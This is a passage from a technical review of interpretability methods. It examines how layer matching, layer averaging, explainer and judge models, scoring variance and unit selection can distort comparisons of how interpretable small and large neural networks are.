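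Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison between trained and random models on one layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The trained version scored only slightly higher on explanations, but it did much better when they tested whether single features could identify known concepts, such as a text's language or a person's profession. The random version scored higher on a measure of how much a classifier's accuracy changes when they remove certain features. They warn against reading much into that, because the classifiers start from a much lower accuracy on the random model. They also suggest that the gap in explanation scores might be partly due to their different scoring task, in which the judge had to say which passages activate a feature, not whether marked tokens were right. Heap and colleagues later added this kind of task and again found similar scores for trained and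 random models.

The two sides disagree less than it might seem. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture more in trained models than in random ones, but they argue that an average explanation score can't show this.

Randomizing the autoencoder instead of the model tests how much of the score depends on what the autoencoder learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on ordinary language models but kept some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

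The version that came closest to full training was not very random, though. It let each feature's direction turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which is a cosine similarity of 0.8. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given target direction, so turning it 37 degrees toward the target raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.6. That may be enough to capture much of the feature.

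## Which layers of a small and a large model should be compared?

OpenAI suggests that later layers are harder to explain, which could account for the lower scores of larger language models. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fall with depth within GPT-2 XL. Larger models usually have more layers, so a larger model's average score could be lower because more of its layers are hard to explain.

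Suppose early-type layers score 0.4 for interpretability and late-type layers score 0.1, whatever the size of the model. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers and the largest has 48. If the 12-layer model had six layers of each type, its average score would be 0.25. If the 48-layer model had 12 early-type and 36 late-type layers, its average would be 0.175. The average would be 30% lower in the larger model, although neither type of layer would be less interpretable.

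The size of the fall depends on the types of the extra layers. If the 48-layer model had 24 layers of each type, it would average 0.25, the same as the small model. If it had only six early-type layers, it would average 0.14. OpenAI's suggestion therefore requires both that later layers are harder to explain and that larger models have a larger share of them.

### Scores at different depths

In some image models, later layers are easier to understand than early ones. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues averaged participants' scores within each layer and correlated the averages with relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers. They found no substantial correlation for most of the nine models, but later layers scored clearly higher in the two trained with CLIP, a ResNet and a vision transformer. The same architectures trained on ImageNet had much smaller correlations.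 The team suggests that training on very large datasets may make later layers clearer and early ones less clear. If so, the two effects could partly cancel in a model's average, and a researcher who tested only early layers could rank the CLIP models differently from one who tested only late layers.

The experiment covered only 84 randomly chosen units per model, so each layer's average rests on few units and could easily hide a weak trend. In the automated study of 835 models, which had far more data, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted layers into 30 groups by relative depth. They found that average scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily, and drop again in the last tenth. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between depth and score was 0.85, but this was calculated from group averages, so depth predicts the score of any single layer less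 well. Some of the rise may also reflect the greater width of later layers.

The depth profile can change during training too. In the team's ResNet-50 training run, the sharp improvement in the first epoch came mostly from later layers, while early layers did not improve.

In language models, at least the older ones, scores get worse in later layers, unlike in image models. This was the case for GPT-2, and Atkinson and Feucht describe a project that found the same trend when explaining dictionary features of BERT, an early language model. Extra late layers would therefore tend to lower a language model's average score and raise an image model's.

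Newer work on SAE features in language models doesn't find a steady decline. *CE-Bench* (2025) tested six layers, from layer 0 to layer 25, and reports the highest interpretability at layers 10 and 15. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trained a language model to explain SAE features and tested it on Gemma 2 9B at five depths. All its explanation scores were highest 30% of the way through the model and dipped at 50%. After that, the scores for explaining what activates a feature recovered and stayed above 80%, while the scores for explaining how the feature affects the model's output kept falling, to their lowest at 90%.

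Even that pattern may depend on the explanation method. *From Input to Output* (2026) used an AI agent that revises its explanations over several rounds. Before revision, explanations of features' effects on the output scored 0.468 at layer 24 and 0.230 at layer 0. After revision, they scored 0.697 at layer 24 and 0.682 at layer 0. Because the gap almost disappeared when the explanations improved, it is weak evidence of a difference between the layers themselves.

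### Four ways to pair layers

A researcher could avoid the layer-mix problem by comparing matching layers instead of whole models, but would first have to decide which layers match. There are at least four options:

- *Absolute index* pairs layers with the same number, such as the ninth layer of each model.
- *Relative depth* pairs layers at the same fraction of the way through.
- *Similarity of representations* pairs layers whose activations carry the most similar information.
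- *Function* pairs the layers where some ability or kind of information appears, or is strongest.

The choice between matching layers by absolute index and matching them by relative depth can by itself create a trend in interpretability with model size. For example, layer 9 of a 12-layer model matches layer 9 of a 44-layer model by absolute index, but layer 33 by relative depth.

Suppose a layer's score depends only on its index, starting from 0.50 and falling by 0.01 per layer. Layer 9 then scores 0.41 in both models, but layer 33 of the large model, which is at the same relative depth as layer 9 of the small one, scores 0.17. A researcher who matched layers by relative depth would wrongly report that the larger model was much less interpretable. Now suppose the score depends only on relative depth, falling linearly from 0.50 at the input to 0.10 at the output. Layer 9 then scores 0.20 in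 the small model and 0.42 in the large one, so a researcher who matched layers by index would wrongly report that the larger model was much more interpretable.

### Do larger models stretch the same computation?

Matching layers by relative depth is right if a larger model spreads the smaller model's computation over more layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested whether this happens in two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion and 48. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's residual stream from the small model's, and measured the error relative to the magnitude of the large model's stream.

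The maps worked best between layers at about the same relative depth, so for this pair of models, matching layers by similarity gives roughly the same answer as matching them by relative depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more like a stretched version of the smaller one than a model that does entirely new computations. But the method requires models that share a vocabulary, and its results are reliable only if the models were trained independently. It also compares whole residual streams, and two layers can carry similar information even when the individual neurons in one are easier to interpret than those in the other.

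Csordás and colleagues also found that the models they studied change near the middle. Earlier layers build on one another's results, while later layers mostly refine the prediction of the next token. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for this change in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. Their main measure is the layer where the model switches from mostly erasing what is in the residual stream to strengthening it. Their second is the layer where the prediction readable from the residual stream gets close to the final one. The table gives both measures for the instruction-tuned models on a test of everyday language understanding.

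| Parameters | Layers | Layer where strengthening begins | Relative depth | Relative depth by the second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 17 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 7B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 14B | 48 | 28 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 32B | 64 | 44 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The change comes at a fairly stable relative depth by the main measure, although it moves from layer 17 to layer 44. By the second measure, it comes somewhat later in larger models. If late-type layers are those after the change, neither measure suggests that larger Qwen models have a greater share of them, so the layer mix would not lower the larger models' average scores. This may not hold for GPT-2. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second measure put the change at layer 2 on one set of math problems and at layer 25 on another.

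*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) describes what different theories of depth predict. If each layer builds a new level of abstraction on the one before, models of different depths should have similar early layers at the same index, and a deeper model should add new levels at the end. Matching layers by absolute index would then be right, at least for the early layers. If a deeper model instead goes through the same transformation in smaller steps, each layer should change the residual stream less as the number of layers grows.

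Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream. In Pythia models of different depths, the first and last layers turned it by similarly large angles. The middle layers turned it much less, and their average angle was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so it was about half as large in a model with twice as many layers. The changes made by neighboring layers also had little in common, which doesn't fit the idea that the residual stream follows a smooth path through the layers. From these results and experiments on small artificial networks, they conclude that most layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging out one another's mistakes.

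For language models, these results favor comparing the first layer with the first, the last with the last, and the middle layers by relative depth. If the middle layers do similar work, small errors in pairing them should matter little. The mix of layers also changes with size, because the first and last layers make up 17% of a 12-layer model but 4% of a 48-layer model. If units in those two layers are unusually easy or hard to interpret, they will affect the small model's average more.

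### Matching by function

The strongest evidence against relative depth comes from neuroscience. In *Scale matters*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used electrodes to record brain activity in epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. They then tested how well each layer of a language model predicted the activity at each word. Their main comparison used four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, all trained on the same text.

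In the smallest model, brain activity was best predicted about three-quarters of the way through (around layer 9 of 12). In the largest, most electrodes were best predicted by a layer in the first quarter (the first 11 of 44). The peak therefore came much earlier in relative depth, although its absolute index hardly changed. Hong and colleagues found the same relative shift in three other model families. They conclude that larger models take about as many layers as smaller ones to form the rich, abstract representations that predict brain activity, and that the later layers become more specialized for predicting the next word.

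Matching these models by relative depth would pair layer 9 of the small model with layer 33 of the large one, which is well past where most electrodes peak. If the early phase always takes the same number of layers, larger models also have a greater share of late layers, as OpenAI's suggestion requires.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple stretching of the computation. The training text probably isn't the reason, since the Pythia models that Liu and colleagues measured were trained on the same collection as GPT-Neo. But the methods measure different things, because the linear maps are fitted to predict everything in the residual stream, while the brain recordings capture only the part that resembles human language processing. In the largest model, performance also declines only gradually after its peak, so the peak's location exaggerates the difference between neighboring layers.

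Matching by function depends heavily on which function the researcher picks. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used probes to find the layer that best separates two kinds of text, those used to test a model and those found in its ordinary use. In Qwen 2.5, that layer's relative depth was 0.97 in the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.02 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Matching by this function would pair almost the last layer of the smaller model with the first layer of the larger one. The best layer also shifted earlier in the largest Gemma 2 model, but it was in the middle of both Llama 3.2 models.

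The probe may not mark the same function in every model. Manek built the probes from activations at the entry to each layer, which at the first layer are just the token embeddings. The 14-billion-parameter model's probe may therefore respond to which words occur in the text, before the model has combined them.

When two models have the same number of layers, matching by absolute index and matching by relative depth pair the same layers, but a function can still be at a different layer in each model. Qwen 2.5 has 28 layers at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The change that Hu and colleagues measured occurs only one layer apart in the two models, while Manek's best layer moves from relative depth 0.96 to 0.56.

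Fine-tuning may also change which layers perform a function. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on a reasoning task. Models that were free to change a lot reached plausible answers in earlier layers on easier problems, but models trained under tighter constraints, which preserved their general language ability, did not. Matching layers by where an answer appears could therefore give different pairs for easy and hard problems.

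### Averaging over layers or over units

A researcher who compares whole models doesn't have to pair layers, but must still decide how much weight to give each one. Zimmermann and colleagues weighted every layer equally in 2023, because convolutional networks usually have more units in later layers. Their 2024 study averaged over all units, which gives wide layers more weight. The choice can reverse a trend in convolutional networks, but it makes no difference for the MLP neurons of most language models, because every layer has the same number of them.

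ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 illustrate this well because they have the same four stages, and nearly all of ResNet-101's extra layers are in the third. Each stage consists of blocks of a few layers. The table shows each stage's share of the sample when only the channels at the end of each block are sampled.

| Stage | Channels per block | Blocks in ResNet-50 | Blocks in ResNet-101 | Weight if blocks count equally | Weight if channels count equally |
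|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 3 | 3 | 19% → 9% | 5% → 2% |
| 2 | 512 | 4 | 4 | 25% → 12% | 14% → 6% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 6 | 23 | 38% → 70% | 41% → 72% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 3 | 3 | 19% → 9% | 41% → 19% |

Suppose channels score 0.70 for interpretability in the first two stages, 0.80 in the third and 0.90 in the fourth, in both networks. If every block counts equally, the average rises from 0.775 in ResNet-50 to 0.788 in ResNet-101, because the larger network's extra blocks are all in the third stage and reduce the weight of the low-scoring early stages. If every channel counts equally, the average falls from 0.822 to 0.810, because the extra blocks mainly reduce the weight of the wide, high-scoring fourth stage. Two studies using these different averages would reach opposite conclusions about which network is more interpretable, even though each stage scores the same in both.

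Relative depth doesn't work well for this pair either. The third stage of ResNet-50 ends about 81% of the way through its blocks, and ResNet-101's ends at about 91%. Comparing the two networks at 85% would therefore match the fourth stage of ResNet-50 with the third stage of ResNet-101.

The type of layer matters too. In the 2024 study, convolutional and linear layers mostly scored higher than normalization layers, by a small but statistically significant amount. The 2023 experiment sampled different types of layer from different models: only the last layers of each block in GoogLeNet, only the feedforward layers in the vision transformers, and convolutional layers, normalization layers and the outputs of skip connections in other networks. Some of the small differences between those models could come from this choice.

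### Testing only the last layer

Colin and colleagues studied six vision transformers but tested only each model's final representation, the one that a classifier or another system would use. This matches layers by function, and it suits someone who wants to know how understandable a model's output features are. The result may not hold for earlier layers.

The final layers may be unusual. In the study of 835 image models, which left out the very last layer, average scores dropped in the last tenth of the network. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested several layers of a DINO model on photographs of birds and found that two automated measures of interpretability were highest before the final layer. If DINOv2 has the same pattern, part of its low score in the experiment by Colin and colleagues may come from the choice of layer. The CLIP models in the 2023 experiment,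 by contrast, had clearer units in later layers, so a last-layer test could favor CLIP over DINOv2 even if their averages over all layers were equal.

Comparing the two supervised transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B, is safer in one respect because both have 12 layers, so their last layers match in index, relative depth and function. The larger model's advantage in localizability could still shrink or reverse in the other 11 layers.

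## Can a low score reflect the explainer and not the unit?

When OpenAI's explanation scores fell with subject size, the subject models grew but the explainer and judge stayed the same. The larger models' neurons may have been harder to understand. They may also have done things that GPT-4, in 2023, could not work out or put into a sentence. To separate the two possibilities, write a score as

score = best achievable score − shortfall,

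where the best achievable score is what an ideal explainer and judge could get from the unit, and the shortfall is how far the actual ones miss it. Suppose scores fall from 0.60 in a small model to 0.45 in a large one. If the shortfall is 0.20 for both, the best achievable score has fallen from 0.80 to 0.65 and the units are less explainable. If the shortfall has grown from 0.20 to 0.35, the best achievable score is 0.80 in both models and nothing has changed except how well this explainer copes.

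Researchers can't observe the best achievable score, so they can only try better explainers and see how far scores rise. A score can fall short because the explainer misses what the unit responds to, the judge misapplies a correct explanation, or the explanation is too short to cover everything the unit does.

### Writing the explanation

Bills and colleagues found that average scores rose with the explainer's capability, though Atkinson and Feucht describe the rise as slow. GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores for the same neurons also improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations.

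*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) measured the effect of the explainer on features of the language model Gemma 2 2B, keeping GPT-4o mini as the judge throughout. Its measures include *clarity* and *purity*. For clarity, the judge writes new text from the description, and the score measures how well the feature's activations separate this text from random text. Purity measures whether the feature activates strongly only in passages that express the described concept.

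| Explainer | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The smallest explainer often failed to keep to a consistent answer format, so some of its low scores come from malformed output.

Puri's team also compared two dictionaries for the same layer. With the same explanation method, clarity was 0.57 for a dictionary of about 16,000 features and 0.46 for one of about 65,000. That 0.11 drop equals the gap between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B as explainers. The team suspects that the wider dictionary has finer features, which are harder for the explainer to describe precisely. If a larger subject model also has finer features, a fixed explainer would describe them less precisely too.

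An explainer's size is only a rough guide to its strength. Puri and colleagues describe an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that outperformed GPT-4o mini after another team trained it on the descriptions with the best simulation scores. But its descriptions had lower purity than those from Puri's method, probably because its training rewarded only the simulation score.

### Judging with the explanation

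Larger models are usually better judges as well. Puri and colleagues had GPT-4o rate about 288,000 passages by whether they expressed a feature's described concept clearly, partly or not at all, then compared other models' ratings with its ratings. On passages that GPT-4o rated as clear cases, Llama-3.2-1B agreed 21% of the time, and the Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters agreed 70%, 86% and 93% of the time. On partial cases, the best of the other judges, GPT-4o mini, agreed only 45% of the time. GPT-4o can be wrong too, but the low agreement suggests that borderline passages are hard to judge. If a larger subject model's features make finer distinctions, more of its test passages will be borderline, and scores could fall even when every explanation is correct.

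A strong judge may instead hide a poor explainer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges can bypass the explanations they receive. Their scores with explanations overlapped strongly with their scores without them. Those explanations described concepts rather than single units, but a judge that can guess the answers from the test material would score well without a good explanation of either.

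Studies that score unit interpretability automatically have found conflicting trends in image models. In the survey of 835 image models by Zimmermann and colleagues, more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used different computed measures and usually found lower interpretability in vision transformers and in smaller, less accurate convolutional networks. The two projects also tested different sets of models, so the choice of measure may not explain the conflict. Scoring the same units with both methods would show whether it does.

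DreamSim, the judge in the 835-model survey, may also favor some subject models. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) explains that DreamSim compares images using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each image) from CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO models. A subject model trained like one of these might group images by resemblances that DreamSim also detects but people don't see. Its units would then score too high.

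DreamSim's average scores correlate at 0.98 with people's, which makes a large bias unlikely, especially as the human experiment included two CLIP models. But part of that correlation probably comes from the wide gap between photographs and synthetic images, which any reasonable judge would reproduce. The 835 models' averages span only 0.11, so even a small bias could change their order.

### What fits in a short text

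Bills and colleagues focused on short natural-language explanations, which they noted may fail for polysemantic neurons and for neurons that represent a single concept people have no word for. Suppose a unit fires equally often on m unrelated, rare topics, and a short explanation can name only one. A judge who applies the explanation perfectly identifies 1/m of the firings with no false positives, so the correlation is about 1/√m. A unit with four topics scores 0.50 and one with nine scores 0.33. An explanation that listed every topic would score 1 for both.

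*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that limiting the length of explanations can lower scores more for a larger model. With two explainers limited to ten words, simulation scores fell for SAE features of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with eight billion parameters, but hardly changed for features of Pythia-160M, which has 160 million. A comparison that requires very short explanations could therefore exaggerate the gap between these two models. Size may not be the cause, because Apertus also had an SAE dictionary four times as wide and different training data.

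Longer explanations may not be enough, because ordinary language is often vague. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* questions whether it is a good medium for explanations. Explainers could be trained to write in a stricter form of English, but readers would then need training to understand it. Atkinson and Feucht quote the argument that, in that case, a formal language such as a programming language might be better. A change of format could help one model more than another, because a short program can exactly describe a unit that counts brackets but not one that responds to sarcasm.

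### How much the scoring procedure matters

Van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much scores for the two models' features depend on the scoring procedure. They compared four text collections, five random draws of the example passages, two explainers, three rewordings of each explanation and three types of sparse autoencoder. The table gives each choice's share of the variation in *simulation* scores, where the judge predicts activations, and *detection* scores, where it predicts which passages activate the feature. The shares exclude differences between features.

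| Source of variation | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 38% | 39% | 60% | 46% |
| Draw of passages | 50% | 47% | 20% | 17% |
| Explainer | 5% | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Wording | 4% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Autoencoder type | 2% | 3% | 1% | 15% |

The explainer's share was small in this experiment, between 5% and 11% for all four kinds of score. But the team deliberately chose two explainers of similar capability, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini. The share would probably be much larger if the explainers were a one-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o. Gemini Flash was also the only judge, so the experiment can't show how much the judge matters.

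The choice of passages had a surprisingly large effect on simulation scores. For each of five draws, the team randomly selected ten of the 100 passages that activated a feature most strongly. The average simulation score ranged across the draws from −0.12 to 0.52 for Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 for Apertus. For one Pythia feature, all five explanations were nearly identical descriptions of algebraic equations, yet the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute such swings to the passages used for testing, so a low score can occur even when neither the explainer nor the unit is at fault.

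The draw with the highest average was also the same for both models, as was the draw with the lowest. This suggests that something common to the two runs, perhaps the random seed, caused much of the variation between draws. The models' averages were within 0.07 of each other on any single draw, but scoring Pythia on the best draw and Apertus on the worst would have produced a gap of 0.65.

### An explainer that suits one model better

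An explainer can be strong in general but badly matched to a particular subject. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several language models to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer received a feature's direction as a vector, rather than example passages. The vector was inserted where a word's embedding would normally go, and the explainer learned to produce the feature's description from a public database.

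The team then tested the explainers on features left out of training. A language model rated how well each new description matched the database's, and a simulation score measured how well the new description predicted activations. The last column gives simulation scores for descriptions of whole activation vectors, which the explainers had not trained on. All scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Match with database | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, whole activations |
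|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting map | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama is the most capable model in the table, but it was the worst explainer when the linear map between its internal vectors and the subject's started out random. It needs this map because its vectors have more dimensions than the subject's. Training the map beforehand to match the two models' activations on ordinary text closed most of the gap in the first column and all of the gap in simulation scores for SAE features. Both rows use the same explainer, so the low scores in the first row came mostly from a poor fit with the subject.

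Li and colleagues found the same advantage on a different task, with Qwen3-8B as the subject. The explainers predicted how Qwen's output would change when the researchers replaced some of its internal activations. Qwen was exactly right 64% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 54%. Each model explained itself better than the other model did, so a single ranking of explainers by strength can't describe both results.

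The fit between explainer and subject is therefore a separate confounder. Suppose a small and a large subject have equally clear features, but the explainer belongs to the large one's family. If sharing a family raises the score by six points, about as much as Llama's advantage over Qwen in the first column, the large model will appear six points more interpretable. Using each model to explain its own features would even out the fit, but the larger subject would then have the more capable explainer.

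Most studies use explainers that read text, so mismatched vectors aren't a problem for them, but other kinds of mismatch may be. Puri and colleagues warn that a language model might describe a feature for an English concept by naming only the concept, but also name the language when the same concept appears in another language. This inconsistency could affect the scores of a multilingual subject model like Apertus more than those of a mainly English one.

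### Pictures as explanations

In image models, the explanation is often a synthetic image, and the method that makes it can also suit one network better than another. Researchers developed this method mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that two of its settings, the number of optimization steps and the weight on diversity, did not transfer well to other networks. The diversity weight makes the images for a unit differ from one another so that they can show several meanings. The best values for these settings could differ even between two units in the same layer.

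They therefore tuned the settings separately for each unit. They let each run continue until progress slowed, then searched for the highest diversity weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. This made the images comparable in how strongly they activate a unit, but not necessarily in how easily a person can interpret them. They kept the method's other design choices, which came from work on GoogLeNet.

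This part of the experiment excluded the two vision transformers. An existing method for transformers produced intelligible images only when it added large amounts of noise, which made it close to a random search. Excluding them was reasonable, but the results with synthetic images therefore cover only the seven convolutional networks.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that interpretability scores with synthetic images seemed to fall as the networks' accuracy rose. Scores with photographs, which need no tuning, did not show this pattern. Researchers designed the synthetic-image method for GoogLeNet, one of the less accurate networks in the set, so part of the fall may reflect the method working less well on other networks.

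*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that the choice of method can affect clarity ratings even when the units stay the same. Four people and two AI models rated images generated by three methods for the same 100 SAE features. The people and both AI models gave the same method the highest clarity ratings.

### Weak and strong explainers compared

Testing a small and a large subject model with both a weak and a strong explainer gives four scores. The table uses invented scores to show four patterns they might form.

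| Pattern | Weak explainer, small subject | Weak explainer, large subject | Strong explainer, small subject | Strong explainer, large subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes | 60 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| Gap stays | 60 | 40 | 75 | 55 |
| Gap appears | 40 | 40 | 75 | 55 |
| Explainers swap places | 70 | 55 | 65 | 75 |

If a weak explainer scores 20 points lower on the large model's units than on the small model's, but a strong explainer does equally well on both, then the weak explainer caused the gap and the large model's units must have been explainable.

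If the gap in scores remains with a better explainer, the units are the more likely cause, but the evidence is weaker than if the gap had closed. Both explainers may share a limitation, such as a ten-word limit or a poor judge, and an even better explainer might close the gap.

If the small and large subjects' scores differ only with the strong explainer, this suggests that the weak explainer could explain only simple units, which are equally common in both subjects. The strong explainer can also explain harder units, but fewer of them in the large subject than in the small one. A researcher who used only the weak explainer would wrongly conclude that size makes no difference to interpretability.

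When the explainers are swapped between subject models, the weak explainer does better than the strong one on the small model but worse on the large one. This suggests that the match between explainer and subject model affects the score, since an explainer that was simply stronger should do at least as well on both.

A gap can also shrink because scores are close to their maximum. If the two models score 60 and 40 with a weak explainer but 98 and 94 with a strong one, the test may have become too easy to reveal a difference that still exists.

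Puri and colleagues scored two sets of descriptions for a narrower and a wider dictionary of Gemma 2 2B. With descriptions from the public database Neuronpedia, clarity fell from 0.43 in the narrower dictionary to 0.29 in the wider one. With their own better descriptions, it fell from 0.57 to 0.46. Most of the gap remained, so poor Neuronpedia descriptions don't explain most of it, but both sets consist of short texts, and the limits of short descriptions could still contribute. The study also varies dictionary width, not model size.

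Van der Ben and colleagues used two explainers on models of different sizes. The average simulation score was 0.74 for Pythia-160M and 0.67 for Apertus-8B with Gemini Flash, and 0.75 and 0.71 with GPT-4o mini. Changing the explainer narrowed the gap from about 0.07 to 0.04, but that change is small compared with the variation between draws. The explainers were also too similar in strength to show how a much better one would affect the scores.

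Bills and colleagues varied the explainer, the judge and the subject model in separate experiments. Better explainers raised scores and larger subject models lowered them, but the experiments don't show whether scores would have fallen less steeply with subject size with a better explainer.

### Whose understanding counts?

Whether an explainer's limits count as an error depends on how the score will be used. If people will use the explanations to inspect a model, a unit that only an AI system can understand is uninterpretable for their purposes. If an AI system will do the inspecting, the best available explainer is a better standard than human understanding.

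However, the best available explainer changes over time. If a small model was scored with GPT-4 in 2023 and a large one is scored with a much better explainer today, a difference in their scores could come from the explainer as well as from model size. Researchers would have to rescore the small model whenever they changed the explainer.

Human understanding is a steadier standard, but it varies with expertise, so a model that makes finer distinctions could score lower with online workers than with experts. Automated judges can also outperform people. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports that its computed measures often did better than the human participants. Scores from a judge that notices patterns people miss would overstate how much people understand.

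In studies of human understanding, a good compromise is to have the best available AI system write the explanation and have people use it to predict the unit's behavior. This minimizes the effect of the explainer's failures on the score, while still requiring an explanation that people can follow. Bills and colleagues considered that an explanation might predict a neuron well but make no sense to people, so they checked whether people preferred higher-scoring explanations and found that they did. This is reassuring about GPT-4's explanations, but preferring an explanation is easier than using it to predict what a neuron will do.

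## Which units are tested, and how many?

Two studies can use the same models, layers and explainer and still disagree because they tested different units. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The best units averaged 0.99 in both, while the worst averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Whole models in the same survey averaged between 0.80 and 0.91, so the choice of units can matter far more than the choice of model.

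Each way of choosing units describes a different population.

| Selection rule | What the average describes |
|---|---|
| Random | A typical unit in the sampled layers |
| Most important | The units that are most active or most affect the output |
| Shared inputs | The units each model relies on for those inputs |
| Hand-picked | Only the examples themselves |

Hand-picked examples tend to favor larger models because there are more units to choose from. If scores in a small and a large model follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of the small model's 1,000 units will score about 0.82 and the best of the large model's 10,000 about 0.89.

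A unit can also rank among the best by luck. Van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten and twenty highest-scoring SAE features on each of several random draws of passages. For three of their four scores, the lists from different draws overlapped about as much as random lists would, or less.

### Random units and important units

A random sample gives every unit the same chance of being picked, although some account for much more of the activation than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured each SAE feature's *dominance*, its average share of the total activation on an input. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation. A random sample of 100 features from a dictionary of 16,000 has about a 6% chance of including any of those ten.

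To score a feature, they gave a judge its explanation and three inputs with low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank the inputs by activation. Guessing would be right one time in six. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the judge was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap persisted when they matched features by firing frequency. It was larger in some types of autoencoder and absent in two of the seven types. They sampled fewer than 50 features per autoencoder on average, so the result is more reliable for the whole collection than for any one autoencoder.

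In one type of dictionary, called BatchTopK, scores rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter of features to 69.9% in the least dominant. The plain average is 65.9%. An average weighted by activation is about 62.1% if the top quarter carries 90% of the activation, and about 64.5% if it carries 50%. So two models could differ by more than two points on the weighted average even if each quarter scored the same in both. Zhang and Wang found that activation is usually more concentrated in dictionaries that allow fewer active features per input, so the researcher's settings can produce this difference.

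They recommend sampling from each quarter separately so that a researcher can report either average. But dominance is only one sense of importance, since a very active feature can have little effect on the output.

### Features chosen by the same images

In their 2026 study of vision transformers, Colin and colleagues defined a feature's importance by its effect on the output, and used the same images for every model. They randomly chose one image from each of the 559 broader classes that the 1,000 ImageNet labels fall into. They trained a linear classifier on each model's final representation. For each image, they ranked the SAE features by activation multiplied by the gradient, which is how quickly the classifier's output changes as the feature's activation changes. They tested the top three features for each image, giving 1,677 trials per model. Many features ranked in the top three for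 several images, so there were fewer distinct features than trials.

| Model | Distinct features | Share of dictionary | Trials per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 1,012 | 26% | 1.7 |
| ViT-B | 1,305 | 17% | 1.3 |
| DINOv2 | 1,119 | 15% | 1.5 |
| DINOv3 | 1,018 | 13% | 1.6 |
| SigLIP | 896 | 12% | 1.9 |
| CLIP | 545 | 7% | 3.1 |

This method makes the subject matter comparable across models, so a model can't score higher just because the sample happened to include more of its features for easy subjects. Every feature tested also matters for recognizing something in the images.

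The selection leaves out most of each dictionary, including 74% of ViT-S's features and 83% of ViT-B's. Some of the omitted features might have ranked in the top three for a different photograph from the same class. Others may matter only for tasks other than ImageNet classification, such as reading text in an image. The scores therefore describe the features each model uses most when classifying these images.

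Testing three features per image may also cover less of what determines a larger model's prediction. For example, the top three might account for 60% of the small model's prediction but only 20% of the large model's, because the large model spreads the evidence over more features. If lower-ranked features are harder to understand, the test will miss more of the large model's difficult features.

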